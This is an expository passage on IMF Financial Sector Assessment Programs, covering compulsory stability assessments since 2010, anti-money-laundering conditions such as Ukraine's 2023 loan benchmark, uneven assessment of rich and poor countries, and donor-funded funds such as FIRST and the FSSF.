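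The FATF normally evaluates its own members. The IMF or World Bank can lead instead if the country and the FATF agree, but the report counts as an official FATF evaluation only after the FATF's members approve it. IMF staff led the evaluations of Canada, Italy, China and South Africa during the round that began in 2014.

The IMF also uses assessments by other bodies. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) observes that assessments contribute to the IMF's surveillance and other main activities whoever carries them out. An FSAP team can draw on a recent FATF evaluation instead of repeating it. Since 2014 the Board has allowed staff more flexibility over how an FSAP deals with money laundering, so a full new assessment is no longer standard.

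Money laundering came up early in Article IV reviews, and not only for poor or offshore countries. Directors raised questions about American practices in July 2001, and staff answered in a separate paper, the IMF's *Anti-Money Laundering Practices* (2001). By early 2004, staff had used the results of a questionnaire on money laundering in 76 reviews. Since 2011, staff have had to discuss laundering or related crimes when these are serious enough to threaten a country's stability or the working of the international monetary system, but discussion is otherwise optional. The strategy review that the Board completed in 2023 kept the focus on cases that matter to the wider economy.

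By 2010 the FATF was again publishing the names of countries with serious weaknesses, and the IMF went on working with it. The complaint about uniformity applies less to the present lists than to the old one, because the FATF uses the same evaluations for members and non-members. South Africa, a member, was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025, after the IMF-led evaluation had found serious weaknesses. But a country cannot decline to be listed, and some foreign banks withdraw from countries they consider risky. An assessment led by IMF staff can now contribute to the kind of pressure that the Board had wanted to keep out of its programme.

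### A loan condition in Ukraine

The directors had also disagreed about whether to attach conditions on money laundering to loans. In April 2001 many of them accepted such conditions where money laundering affected the wider economy, while a few opposed them altogether. The IMF has since included anti-money-laundering reforms in a number of its programmes.

Ukraine's loan of March 2023 is an example. Ukraine is not a FATF member, though it belongs to a regional body. The reform tied to the loan concerned "politically exposed persons", people who hold or have held high public office. The FATF Recommendations require banks to check these customers more closely because they have more opportunity to take bribes or steal public money. In November 2022, Ukraine's parliament had limited these checks to three years after a person left office. Under FATF guidance, banks should consider the risk a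 former official still poses, not just how long ago the person left.

The programme included a structural benchmark that called for Ukraine to amend its anti-money-laundering law by the end of September 2023, restoring the closer checks in line with the FATF's risk-based approach. Parliament passed the amendment late, on 17 October, but the IMF's Board still completed its next review in December and released about $900 million.

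The IMF's deadline probably helped, because members of parliament were voting on scrutiny of their own bank accounts and had loosened the rules less than a year before. But the European Union also wanted the change, and Ukraine hoped to open membership talks with it that winter, so the IMF was not solely responsible. The condition secured the text of a law, but later assessors will have to judge whether Ukrainian banks then examined former ministers more carefully.

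## Why stability assessments became compulsory for some countries in 2010

Until 2010, any government could decline an FSAP. On 21 September of that year, the IMF's Executive Board made one part of it, the IMF's assessment of financial stability, compulsory for 25 countries and territories with systemically important financial sectors. These sectors are large and connected enough for their troubles to spread abroad. The governments can still refuse to have their supervisors graded against the Basel Core Principles or any other standard.

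### The weakness of a voluntary programme

The financial crisis of 2007–09 started in the United States and spread through the banks of other rich countries, including many whose officials had written the Basel rules. The IMF was supposed to look out for such dangers in its Article IV reviews, but it examined banks most thoroughly in a separate exercise, the FSAP. The United States did not complete its first FSAP until 2010.

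The IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010) explains why the FSAP worked poorly as a form of surveillance. The program was legally technical assistance, so countries could choose whether to take part. Assessments were not tied to the Article IV timetable, and the average gap between a country's assessments was six to seven years. In developing and emerging economies, they often covered subjects with little bearing on stability. The division of work agreed with the World Bank in 2009 had eased this last problem, but participation was still voluntary.

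A voluntary programme makes sense when the country that asks for help gets most of the benefit, but less sense when a country's banks can do serious damage abroad, because a government that turns down an assessment bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Britain's representative, David Ronicle, later made this argument to the IMF's Executive Board, calling the FSAP "a global public good" and saying the crisis had "found us all asleep at the wheel" (*Executive Board Minutes 21/46-1*, 2022). He accepted that the assessments could feel burdensome to countries with large financial centres, such as his own, but thought they were worth it.

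### How the Board used Article IV

The directors agreed in principle in April 2010 to consider compulsory assessments, and settled the details in September. They spelled out what an existing duty meant for certain members instead of amending the IMF's treaty, which would have required American consent.

The requirement rests on Article IV, which obliges every member to work with the IMF and other members to promote a stable system of exchange rates. A banking crisis can disrupt exchange rates, for example when investors pull their money out of a country, so the IMF already looked at financial policies in every Article IV consultation. A crisis in a systemically important financial sector could be especially disruptive. The IMF's Board concluded that the IMF should examine such sectors more closely, and that a regular stability assessment was part of the consultation that members with these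 sectors were already required to hold.

The Board amended the decision in 2013 and 2021. According to the current text published by the IMF, a member with a systemically important financial sector "shall engage in a financial stability assessment", yet the decision "does not impose new obligations on members". These provisions are consistent because the treaty already required members to consult with the IMF, and the Board specified one subject that the consultations must cover.

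The legal basis also limits what the IMF can demand. The member must consult and make its officials available to discuss the subjects of the assessment with IMF staff, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. If its policies could harm other countries, the IMF may suggest alternatives but cannot impose them.

For all other members, the FSAP is still a service they can request. The IMF files the Board's 2021 conclusions on the programme under Article V, Section 2(b) of its treaty, where it also files the Board's conclusions on the Standards and Codes Initiative. The programme therefore has two legal bases. Uzbekistan asked for its assessment, while France must have one as part of its Article IV surveillance.

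Euro area members have handed some of their financial policies to common institutions, so a national ministry cannot answer for everything the IMF examines. The European Central Bank, for example, supervises the largest banks. Under the 2021 amendment, IMF staff also carry out an assessment with the common institutions, as often as they assess the member on the most frequent schedule. The findings form part of each member's assessment.

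### What became compulsory, and what did not

The Board modelled the compulsory assessment on the three elements of the IMF's part of an FSAP, and defined each in more detail:

- Staff evaluate the main near-term risks to financial stability: where they come from, how likely they are and how much damage they could do. They use stress tests and other figures as well as their own judgement.
- They assess the authorities' policies for keeping the system stable. This includes how effective supervision is, how well the responsible bodies work together, the quality of their published analysis and the effectiveness of monetary policy.
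- They assess whether the authorities could manage a crisis. They look at deposit insurance, emergency lending by the central bank and the procedures for dealing with failing banks, and at how much of the cost could fall on the government's own finances.

The present text adds a fourth element where it is relevant: whether the country's financial policies could significantly affect stability elsewhere in the world.

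In 2010, as in 2001, the directors stressed that assessments against standards would remain voluntary. The World Bank's work on financial development also stayed voluntary.

| | Members with systemically important financial sectors | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Stability assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Grading against a standard | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| World Bank's development assessment, in developing and emerging economies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
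| Publication of the FSSA | Expected, but voluntary | Expected, but voluntary |

A government can add a voluntary assessment against international standards to its compulsory stability assessment. In the 2025 round, Switzerland's FSAP included an assessment against the Basel Core Principles, and the IMF planned a full assessment of France against the international principles for insurance supervision.

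The IMF can therefore require some members to discuss the stability of their financial systems, but it cannot force countries to be assessed against rules written by a small group. Of the 25 jurisdictions on the 2010 list, all but Austria and Ireland then had seats on the Basel Committee, the small group that wrote the Core Principles. Most countries that had no part in writing them were not on the list, and were assessed against these principles mainly through FSAPs that they requested.

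In practice, however, a stability assessment overlaps with an assessment against a standard. IMF staff have to judge how effective a country's supervision is, and the Core Principles are the obvious reference for what good supervision looks like. Staff could criticise a central bank for failing to examine whole banking groups without grading it under Principle 12. A government on the list can avoid the 29 grades but must still let IMF staff examine its supervisor.

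Some countries have also promised more than the IMF requires. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which replaced the Financial Stability Forum in 2009, brings together the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the main economies. According to the FSB's *Leading by Example*, its members have committed to an FSAP every five years and to disclosing how far they follow international standards, notably by publishing the detailed assessments behind their ROSCs. They made this commitment to one another, and the IMF's treaty does not require it. It also covers countries that the IMF had left off its mandatory list. The IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* names Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa as members of the G20 group of large economies that took part regularly without having to.

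### New subjects in a compulsory assessment

The three elements are broad enough for staff to assess risks for which no agreed standard exists. By 2021, staff were running about two pilot assessments a year on each of climate risk, financial technology and cyberattacks. For example, they had examined how the move away from fossil fuels could affect Norway's financial system and how natural hazards could affect the Philippines'.

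The directors disagreed about how far FSAPs should go in covering climate risk. Ronicle expected every FSAP to consider it, and did not want the IMF to wait until other bodies had agreed on standards. He thought the IMF should leave writing those standards to others, but should assess whether a risk was serious enough to affect the whole economy. The American representative, Elizabeth Shortino, strongly supported bringing climate into FSAPs but wanted climate risk analysis to remain voluntary. The US government has since come to oppose the IMF's climate work altogether.

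### How the IMF chooses the countries

The Executive Board approves the method for selecting member countries, and the managing director then uses it to identify them, in consultation with the Board. In 2010 the method considered the size of a country's financial sector and how closely it was connected to those of other countries. A small economy could therefore qualify if it had a large international financial industry, as Luxembourg did.

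A few directors wanted the method to also account for risks and vulnerabilities. The IMF selects countries where a crisis would do a lot of damage abroad, whether or not a crisis is likely. A country with very fragile banks can stay off the list if few foreigners have money in them. The IMF can raise the problem in the country's Article IV review, but it cannot insist on an FSAP.

In December 2013, the Board adopted a new method that gave more weight to connections between countries. It differs from the old one in three ways:

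- It takes more account of the pattern of connections. A country that deals mainly with other financial centres can pass on trouble more widely than one that does the same amount of business with an isolated neighbour.
- It covers a wider range of exposures, meaning the different ways in which people or firms in one country stand to lose money in another.
- It considers price contagion. After prices fall in one country, investors may sell similar assets in a second country, even if the banks of the two countries owe each other nothing.

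The new method added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland to the list. In May 2021, the Board kept the method with minor adjustments but introduced two thresholds. A financial sector above the lower threshold counts as systemically important and must be assessed every ten years, or every five if it is also above the higher threshold.

| Decision | Jurisdictions on the list | Basis for selection | Longest interval |
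|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | 25 | Size and interconnectedness | Five years |
| December 2013 | 29 | More weight on interconnectedness, with wider exposures and price contagion | Five years |
| May 2021 | 47 | 2013 method with minor changes and two thresholds | Five or ten years |

The IMF gives a total of 47 jurisdictions for 2021, but its figures for the two groups, 33 on the five-year cycle and 15 on the ten-year cycle, add up to 48. The 2021 decision refers to the thresholds without naming or counting the countries, so it does not resolve the difference. The euro area may be the extra one, because the IMF examines it every five years although it is not an IMF member.

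The five-year interval was a compromise, as a number of directors in 2010 would have preferred three years. Under the decision, the managing director may encourage a member to have an assessment earlier, but the member can refuse. The actual interval can also be a little longer than five or ten years, because each assessment is due with the Article IV review that follows the anniversary of the previous assessment.

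The IMF expanded the list by more than half in 2021, but the change in practice was smaller. Staff told the Board that most of the added jurisdictions were already requesting FSAPs. They estimated that the IMF would need only about one and a half extra staff years annually to carry out the new compulsory assessments without offering fewer voluntary ones. The expansion did make a difference for some jurisdictions, such as Slovakia, which is on the ten-year cycle and had gone without an FSAP since 2007 before the IMF included it in the 2025 round.

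### What the IMF can do when a member is late

The decision on stability assessments sets no penalty of its own. But the duty to consult comes from the treaty, so a member that persistently refused would risk the same penalties as one that refused its Article IV reviews. The IMF would probably be just as reluctant to impose those penalties.

The IMF usually responds to delays by publicizing them. Twice a year, it publishes a list of members whose Article IV reviews or compulsory stability assessments are more than 18 months late. It released the list for the end of December 2025 in February 2026 (IMF, 2026) and the list for the end of June 2026 in August (IMF, 2026). Before being listed for a late stability assessment, a country would normally have gone at least six and a half years without one if it was on the five-year cycle, or eleven and a half years if it was on the ten-year cycle.

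Withholding a loan instalment is a much stronger measure, partly because it happens by default. If Korea had missed its June 1998 deadline, the IMF would have withheld the next payment unless the Board granted a waiver. When a stability assessment is late, the member faces no consequences unless the Board decides to act against it. The countries for which assessments are compulsory include the IMF's largest shareholders, whose directors would take part in that decision.

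Some countries on the list have needed loans. Ireland, for example, asked the IMF for help in November 2010, two months after the decision. When a country borrows, the IMF can make bank reforms a condition of the loan, so it does not need to rely on the country's duty to be assessed. A country that does not expect to borrow, such as Germany or Japan, mainly risks embarrassment if it delays its assessment.

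### The reviews due in 2026

Two IMF reviews could change these rules. The FSAP Review covers the assessment programme, and the Comprehensive Surveillance Review will set priorities for all IMF surveillance over the next five years. On 17 April 2026, the IMF's ministerial committee was still waiting for both (IMF, 2026). The committee wanted the FSAP Review to strengthen surveillance in a focused, risk-based and cost-effective way. It also asked for closer monitoring of risks to financial stability from artificial intelligence, digital assets and non-bank financial firms.

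The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026) schedules both reviews to conclude in the financial year that began in May 2026. Neither appears in the IMF Board calendar for January to 24 June. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* gives the October annual meetings in Bangkok as the target for the surveillance review. In late July, the IMF still described stability assessments as compulsory every five or ten years for countries with systemically important financial sectors and voluntary for other countries. The 2021 rules on which countries must be assessed, how they are selected and how often they are assessed therefore appear to remain in force.

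Under the decision, the Board is expected to review the rules at least every five years. The latest review was due by 12 May 2026 and is overdue. The previous one was even later, coming more than seven years after the review of December 2013.

The Board could shorten the list or lengthen the cycles with another ordinary decision. Making grades compulsory would be harder to justify under Article IV, because the IMF would have to show that a country's score on each principle, not just the effectiveness of its supervision, mattered to exchange rate stability.

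Cost may push the Board towards fewer or narrower assessments. With 33 jurisdictions on a five-year cycle and 15 on a ten-year cycle, the IMF has to complete about eight compulsory assessments a year. The IMF completed seven FSAPs of all kinds in the year to April 2026, according to its *FY2026—Budget Outturn* (2026). The number varies from year to year, so one low figure is weak evidence of a lasting problem. But if the IMF cannot do more, it will have to let some compulsory assessments run late or make volunteers such as Uzbekistan wait. Making volunteers wait would slow the spread of the Core Principles, because most countries outside the Basel Committee are assessed against them only when they volunteer.

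## Why the countries that wrote the standards were assessed late

The dates of the first FSAPs only partly support a common complaint by critics of the IMF and World Bank, that rich countries write the financial rules and poor countries get examined on them. Canada joined the 1999–2000 pilot along with countries such as Cameroon and El Salvador, and five more G7 governments had completed an FSAP by 2006. The United States did not complete its first until 2010, and China followed in 2011.

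| Country | First FSAP | Seat on the Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2000 | 1974 |
| United Kingdom | 2003 | 1974 |
| Germany | 2003 | 1974 |
| Japan | 2003 | 1974 |
| France | 2004 | 1974 |
| Italy | 2006 | 1974 |
| United States | 2010 | 1974 |
| India | 2001 | 2009 |
| Brazil | 2002 | 2009 |
| China | 2011 | 2009 |
| Cameroon | 2000 | None |
| El Salvador | 2000 | None |
| Kazakhstan | 2000 | None |
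| Ghana | 2001 | None |
| Senegal | 2001 | None |
| Uganda | 2001 | None |
| Tunisia | 2002 | None |
| Uzbekistan | 2025 | None |

The years are approximate because an FSAP can take more than a year from the first visit to publication. By the end of 2002, seven of the eight developing countries at the bottom of the table had completed an FSAP, but only one G7 country had. India and Brazil were also assessed early, seven or eight years before they joined the Basel Committee, while China joined before it was assessed.

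Most of these eight developing countries were early volunteers, so they are not typical. Uzbekistan stayed out of the program for a quarter of a century. According to the IMF, 33 of its members had never had an FSAP by the end of 2020. Indonesia, where the IMF had demanded many bank reforms in 1997, did not complete one until 2010, the same year as the United States.

### The United States

The United States accepted part of the Standards and Codes Initiative, but more slowly than most of the G7. According to the IMF and World Bank, Canada had published six reports by the end of 2002, Britain four, France and Italy two each, and Japan one. The United States, Germany and mainland China had published none. The United States agreed to a report on its fiscal transparency, which the IMF published in 2003. Germany completed an FSAP that year, and the United States completed one in 2010.

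The American government's reasons are poorly documented, but the circumstances suggest some. The United States had not drawn on the IMF since the 1970s, so it risked little by declining. An assessment would also have been a lot of work, because four federal agencies supervised banks and savings institutions, two more oversaw securities and derivatives, and the states supervised insurers. Officials may have thought that a country with so much published financial information had little to learn from the IMF.

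Der Spiegel reported in mid-2008 that President Bush, after seven years of refusing, had agreed to an FSAP on condition that it not be completed until he had left office. If that is right, the government changed its position months before Lehman Brothers failed in September.

On 15 November 2008, the leaders of the G20 met in Washington and promised that every member would undergo an FSAP and support transparent assessments of its national regulatory system. The commitment covered China, India and Brazil as well as the G7. It was a political promise with no penalty for breaking it. The United States had apparently already agreed to take part, so the summit's main effect there was probably to make it awkward for the next administration to back out.

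The assessment took place under President Obama. His Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, had been a senior IMF official in 2003 and had approved the staff's review of the Standards and Codes Initiative.

The IMF published its main report in July 2010, days after Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled American financial regulation. Assessors had graded bank supervision against the Basel Core Principles, and securities regulation and insurance supervision against the international standards for those fields. They also examined the systems that settle securities trades. The United States thus volunteered to be graded on several standards at once, which even the compulsory assessments introduced that September do not require.

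The report described a financial system that was recovering but still fragile, with many smaller banks exposed to losses on commercial property. It blamed gaps in regulation and supervision for letting risks build up before the crisis. It also said that having so many overlapping agencies made it hard for any of them to see risks across the whole system. Dodd-Frank abolished one bank supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, but left most of the others in place.

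The IMF assessed the United States again in 2015 and 2020. The 2015 assessment included new grades against the Core Principles, while the 2020 one relied mainly on narrower technical notes. On a five-year cycle, the next assessment would have been due with the first Article IV review after the summer of 2025. The IMF's 2025 round included seven economies with systemically important financial sectors, but the United States was not one of them.

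### China

China's first FSAP, which the IMF and World Bank carried out together, also followed the G20 promise. The main report appeared in November 2011. As in the United States, assessors graded the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets.

They found that the government's influence over lending, rapid credit growth, off-balance-sheet lending and rising property prices were making the system more vulnerable. Stress tests suggested that the largest banks, most of which the government owned, could withstand most of these problems separately but could suffer severely if several occurred together.

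China had its second FSAP in 2017, and its third was part of the 2025 round. The third was to examine how well China supervises the financial business of its large technology companies and whether the authorities could handle a crisis in the world's second-largest financial system.

### Participation and publication by country group

The 2003 review by the IMF and World Bank gives the share of members in each group that had completed at least one ROSC by the end of 2002. Its last column also counts members that had promised one.

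| Group | IMF members | Completed at least one | Completed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe | 15 | 80% | 87% |
| Former Soviet states and Mongolia | 13 | 62% | 69% |
| Advanced economies | 28 | 54% | 82% |
| Middle East, Malta and Turkey | 16 | 50% | 75% |
| Africa | 51 | 45% | 53% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32 | 44% | 69% |
| Developing Asia | 29 | 24% | 31% |
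| All members | 184 | 47% | 63% |

Advanced economies were therefore somewhat more likely than the average member to have had a report, and far more likely than developing Asian economies. Countries in Central and Eastern Europe were by far the most likely to have had one, probably because many of their governments were preparing to join the European Union and wanted to attract investors. The Czech Republic had published 13 reports, more than twice as many as Canada.

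However, a country with one short report on its budget counts the same in these figures as a country with a report in nearly every area. In some areas the critics were right. The World Bank reported on subjects such as corporate governance and insolvency, and by the end of 2002 none of its reports covered an industrial country. Britain had only recently asked for them. The Bank's staff proposed that industrial countries pay for such reports themselves, since the Bank's money was meant for development.

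By the end of 2020, the countries most likely never to have had an FSAP were small or poor. The 33 IMF members that had never had one held only 0.3 percent of the world's financial assets, according to the IMF, while the 63 that had had three or more held about 80 percent. Of 38 countries that had never volunteered for an FSAP, 26 had incomes low enough to qualify for a cheaper, donor-funded review that the IMF introduced in 2017.

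According to the IMF, advanced, middle-income and low-income countries also published a larger share of their FSAP reports from 2010–18 than of those from 2000–09. The increase was greatest in emerging and developing economies, which suggests that their governments had kept more reports private in the first decade. So in some cases the public knew less about supervision in a poor country that had been assessed than in a rich one.

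### Which compulsory assessments are overdue

The IMF's lists of late reviews have rarely, if ever, embarrassed a country over its stability assessment. The IMF reported that no compulsory assessment was more than 18 months late in March 2016 (IMF 2016), May 2017, June 2024 or July 2025.

The 2026 lists mainly concern Article IV reviews. In July 2025, thirteen members were more than 18 months late with these reviews, including Venezuela, Iran, Russia and Sudan. By the end of December, Argentina had joined them and Liberia had dropped out, according to the IMF's February 2026 list. Channel Africa's *Sudan remains on IMF delayed consultation list amid ongoing instability* reports that Sudan was also on the IMF's August 2026 list. The IMF's summary of that list mentions late Article IV reviews but no late stability assessments.

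An assessment can run well behind schedule without appearing on these lists. China and India, both on the five-year cycle, had FSAPs in 2017 and were in the 2025 round. Brazil's previous FSAP was in 2018, and the IMF's *Brazil* (2026) did not appear until July 2026. Part of the reason is probably that the IMF extended its timetable for Article IV reviews during the pandemic. The 18 months' leeway also keeps ordinary delays off the lists.

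Russia is on the five-year cycle and had its last FSAP in 2016, but the July 2025 list counted only its Article IV review as late, by 39 months. Because a stability assessment falls due together with an Article IV review, a country without reviews may never become late for the assessment. The lists are therefore a better guide to which governments have broken off normal contact with the IMF than to which financial systems have gone unexamined for years.

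### Whether the IMF is even-handed

In IMF documents, "even-handedness" means treating members in similar circumstances alike, whatever their wealth or voting power. Unequal treatment can arise in the choice of countries to assess, the content of the reports, or what happens afterwards.

The choice of which countries to assess was most uneven before 2010, when the world's largest financial system had gone a decade without an assessment. According to the IMF, Britain's David Ronicle had this period in mind when he called in 2021 for "rigorous and independent peer review of the most systemic jurisdictions" every five years. IMF staff listed even-handedness among the principles for choosing which countries must be assessed.

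It is harder to tell whether the reports are equally candid. About 90 percent of national authorities that answered the IMF's 2019 survey considered the recommendations clear and candid, but officials are not neutral judges of reports on their own work. For a 2011 study of the years before the crisis, some IMF staff told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders. Their remarks concerned IMF surveillance in general, and the first American FSAP came after the years the study covered.

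More recent evidence suggests that IMF staff are frank with large countries but that the IMF does not always publicise what they write. The Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice* cites two Article IV reports from 2026. One estimated that China's currency was undervalued by 12 to 21 percent, and the other called the path of American public finances "a growing global stability risk". Neither finding appeared in the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or in the ministers' communiqué.

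Stress tests raise a more technical problem. If staff assume a mild recession for one country and a severe one for another, the results are not comparable. But a scenario that suits Germany may make no sense for an oil exporter. The IMF's *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014) recognised this tension and called for standard tools and more guidance on designing scenarios. The IMF also commissioned two professors at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo to study how even-handed the FSAPs were.

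Staff also need good data. By 2021 almost all authorities shared confidential supervisory data for the stress tests, but FSAP teams still had limited access to data that the BIS collects on the largest global banks. This gap matters most in the countries where those banks are based, including the United States and China.

The countries that wrote the standards and the countries that borrowed differ most in the consequences of a poor assessment. When the IMF criticised the overlapping American agencies in 2010, Congress could ignore it without penalty. The European Union also faced no penalty when the Basel Committee gave the EU's capital rules a poor grade in 2014. By contrast, some of the recommendations in Uruguay's 2001 report went into its next loan programme.

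A country's need for money matters more here than its income. Greece had no FSAP between 2006 and the IMF's *Greece* (2026), yet the government had to carry out extensive bank reforms under the loans it received from 2010. Greece was a rich country in the euro area, but it had lost access to ordinary borrowing.

The FATF can also put countries on its grey list, including its own members. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership but did not list it, because listing depends on a country's overall results. South Africa, another member, had worse overall results and went on the list.

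Countries also gave different reasons for not following recommendations. In the IMF's 2019 survey, those with systemically important financial sectors most often cited technical disagreement, while others more often said that the FSAP was too recent or that they lacked the capacity. A supervisor with hundreds of economists is better able to dispute the IMF's advice than a small central bank is.

### How much the institutions' defence explains

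The IMF and World Bank can defend the pattern on the grounds that they had few staff, participation was voluntary, and countries with weaker supervision needed the help more.

The shortage of staff was real, but it explains the American delay poorly. One of the staff's own criteria in 2003 was the benefit to stability, and by that criterion the United States should have been among the first countries assessed. The IMF could also have afforded the American assessment, even at several times the average cost. In the years before the 2014 review, it spent $13–15 million a year on 14 to 16 FSAPs, or a little under $1 million each.

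Scarce resources better explain what happened to poorer countries after 2010. The 2014 review acknowledged that compulsory assessments had left less room for voluntary ones, especially for low-income countries. In 2014–19 the supply of voluntary FSAPs roughly matched demand, and work began about a year after a country's formal request. The cheaper donor-funded review helped supply match demand, but it meant that some of the poorest countries received a different service from rich countries.

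Participation was voluntary, so the United States and China could stay out, but that does not explain why they did when Canada, Britain and Japan took part. Declining was harder for a government that hoped for a loan or technical assistance.

Greater need is a fair reason for assessing countries such as Cameroon and Ghana early. A small central bank with few trained inspectors may get more from outside experts than the Bank of England does. But it was a bad reason for leaving out the United States, because in 2008 weak supervision there did more damage abroad than weak supervision in any poor country. In 2021 staff decided not to count the likelihood of a crisis when choosing which countries must be assessed, partly because publicly naming a country as high-risk could alarm markets.

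Need and scarce resources therefore explain much of the attention to developing countries and most of the World Bank's choices, but very little of why the United States and China were assessed so late. Those two governments could decline an assessment without losing anything they needed from the IMF, and they did so until a crisis and a public promise to their peers made it embarrassing to keep declining.

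## Donor-funded technical help as the inducement to adopt standards

Countries with few trained supervisors often had a reason to accept an assessment because it could lead to free help with the weaknesses it found. The United States and China did not have this reason. Donors have backed three funds for this kind of help.

### The three funds

The oldest is the Financial Sector Reform and Strengthening Initiative (FIRST), which donors announced in April 2002. According to International Information Programs, the donors argued that IMF and World Bank assessments had already identified needs in more than 60 countries, but that many of those countries lacked the money or expertise to act on the advice. The handbook *Financial Sector Assessment* also describes FIRST as a way to follow up on FSAPs and ROSCs.

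The World Bank's *FIRST Strengthens Financial Sectors* (2015) counts more than 680 FIRST projects in over 120 countries, costing more than $135 million. That is about $200,000 per project, enough for a few months of expert advice but not for rebuilding a supervisory agency. Sixteen projects over about a decade helped countries set up or improve deposit insurance, according to The Himalayan Times' *Insurance systems*. FIRST later began to fund longer programmes too. The World Bank says its projects since 2007 helped bring in over $900 million from other donors and agencies, though some of them might have given the money anyway.

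The IMF's AML/CFT thematic fund, founded in 2009, was the first IMF thematic fund financed with outside money. It helps governments meet a single standard, the FATF Recommendations. The fund pays for IMF staff and outside experts who draft laws, help governments assess their laundering risks, and train bank supervisors and the agencies that analyse suspicious transactions. The IMF's *2026 Technical Assistance Catalog* also lists free help in preparing for a FATF-style evaluation.

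The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF) started in November 2017. It pays for Financial Sector Stability Reviews (FSSRs), the cheaper alternative to an FSAP for poorer countries, and for several years of help after each review. It also helps countries produce better financial statistics. The IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund Phase I Key Achievements Report* (2025) lists 26 FSSRs and 101 follow-up missions by the end of the fund's first phase in December 2024, although other sources paid for five of the reviews.

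| | FIRST | AML/CFT fund | FSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2002 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Donors | A group of governments, including Switzerland | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | Britain, China, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, Switzerland, the European Investment Bank; Korea in the second phase |
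| Money | Over $135 million by 2015 | About $37.8 million pledged for the phase that began in 2020 | $28.8 million for the first phase, 2017–24 |
| Eligible countries | Low- and middle-income | Mainly those eligible for development aid | Over 90 low-income, lower-middle-income and fragile states |

The figures for the AML/CFT fund come from the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III Sixth Annual Report* (2026). Nine of the fund's twelve donors were there at the start of Phase III, according to the IMF's *AML/CFT Thematic Fund Phase III First Annual Report* (2021). Britain, Italy and Korea joined later. Korea, whose IMF programme in 1997–98 included reforms to its bank supervision, now helps pay for similar reforms in other countries.

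### From diagnosis to regulation in Uzbekistan

An FSSR has four parts, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Stability Fund FY2025 Annual Report* (2025). IMF staff and experts first review how well the authorities can identify and limit risks to the financial system. They also check whether the country has the data needed for this work. They then write a work plan to address the gaps they find, with the most important steps first, and the IMF develops a follow-up project from that plan.

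Uzbekistan went through this process before its first FSAP. The IMF published the FSSR in December 2020 and agreed a work plan with the central bank a year later. At that point Uzbekistan had no macroprudential policy (rules meant to protect the banking system as a whole and not just individual banks). The plan covered macroprudential policy, stress tests, and emergency central bank lending to banks that run short of cash.

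Work began in March 2022. A resident adviser spent almost two years in the central bank's new financial stability department and helped it set up a macroprudential policy. IMF staff and short-term experts worked on the other two subjects, mostly on visits in 2023 and 2024.

One result was a regulation on emergency lending. It set out how the central bank should judge whether a bank is solvent, what interest to charge, how long a loan can last, and what collateral and conditions to demand. The experts also trained staff to rehearse such a loan. The FSSF spent about $795,000 of the $901,000 budgeted for the project.

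The IMF calls the project's implementation excellent, and the central bank gained rules and tools it had lacked. But when assessors graded Uzbekistan against the Basel Core Principles in November 2024, they found that its definition of a bad loan was too narrow and that it did not supervise banking groups as a whole. Neither subject was in the FSSF work plan. The IMF had agreed the plan's scope with the Uzbek authorities and coordinated it with other agencies, including the World Bank, so the omission was not necessarily a mistake. But a country can complete a successful project and still have serious gaps in areas the project did not cover.

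Kosovo had its FSSR in 2019, and the process led the central bank to revise the banking law in 2024 to bring it closer to international standards. That is slow compared with a loan programme. In 1997, Korea's parliament passed its supervision law within four weeks of the government's first letter to the IMF.

### How help differs from a loan condition

Technical help makes a standard easier for a government to adopt, whereas a loan condition penalizes the government for rejecting it. A central bank that wants to apply Basel III needs people who can understand the accord, fit it to local law and inspect banks under the new rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo had few such people. After its FSSR in September 2022, experts reviewed its rules on capital, liquidity and lending to people connected with a bank. They used simplified versions of Basel III where necessary, helped rewrite the inspection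 manual and trained junior inspectors.

Technical help can also create supporters for a standard inside the government. An inspector trained in a Basel method has skills that are worth more if the central bank keeps using it, and the staff of a new department have a reason to defend the rules they administer. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because officials who ask for help probably favoured the standard already.

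Many more countries receive training in the standards than write them. The Financial Stability Institute's *2025 in review* reports that 288 public authorities from 155 jurisdictions subscribed to its online lessons that year. The institute is part of the BIS and runs a course on bank supervision jointly with the IMF.

Technical help and loan conditions often come together. According to the IMF, more than half of the 26 FSSRs took place in countries that already had an IMF loan programme or entered one within three years. In Congo and Sierra Leone, better financial supervision was both an FSSR recommendation and a structural benchmark in the loan. The loan set a deadline for the reform, and the experts helped carry it out. It is therefore hard to tell how much these governments would have done for the help alone.

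### What donors choose to pay for

A government has to request help, but donors decide which kinds of help get a fund. Donors also sit on each fund's steering committee, which approves its work plan. In the FSSF, the committee, on which the World Bank is also represented, approves the list of countries that receive follow-up projects, according to the IMF's *The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF)*.

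Most donors belong to the bodies that write the standards. All nine governments that have paid into the FSSF have seats on the Basel Committee. Eleven of the AML/CFT fund's twelve donors are FATF members, and the twelfth, Qatar, belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is itself a FATF member. The United States is not a donor to either fund.

Donors seem to care a great deal about money laundering. They have pledged more to the current phase of the AML/CFT fund than they gave to the FSSF over its first seven years, even though the FSSF covers bank supervision, crisis management, statistics and other areas. Regulation and supervision accounted for only 42 percent of the FSSF's follow-up missions. These figures leave out other sources of help, such as the IMF's regional centres, so they don't show donors' priorities across all technical assistance.

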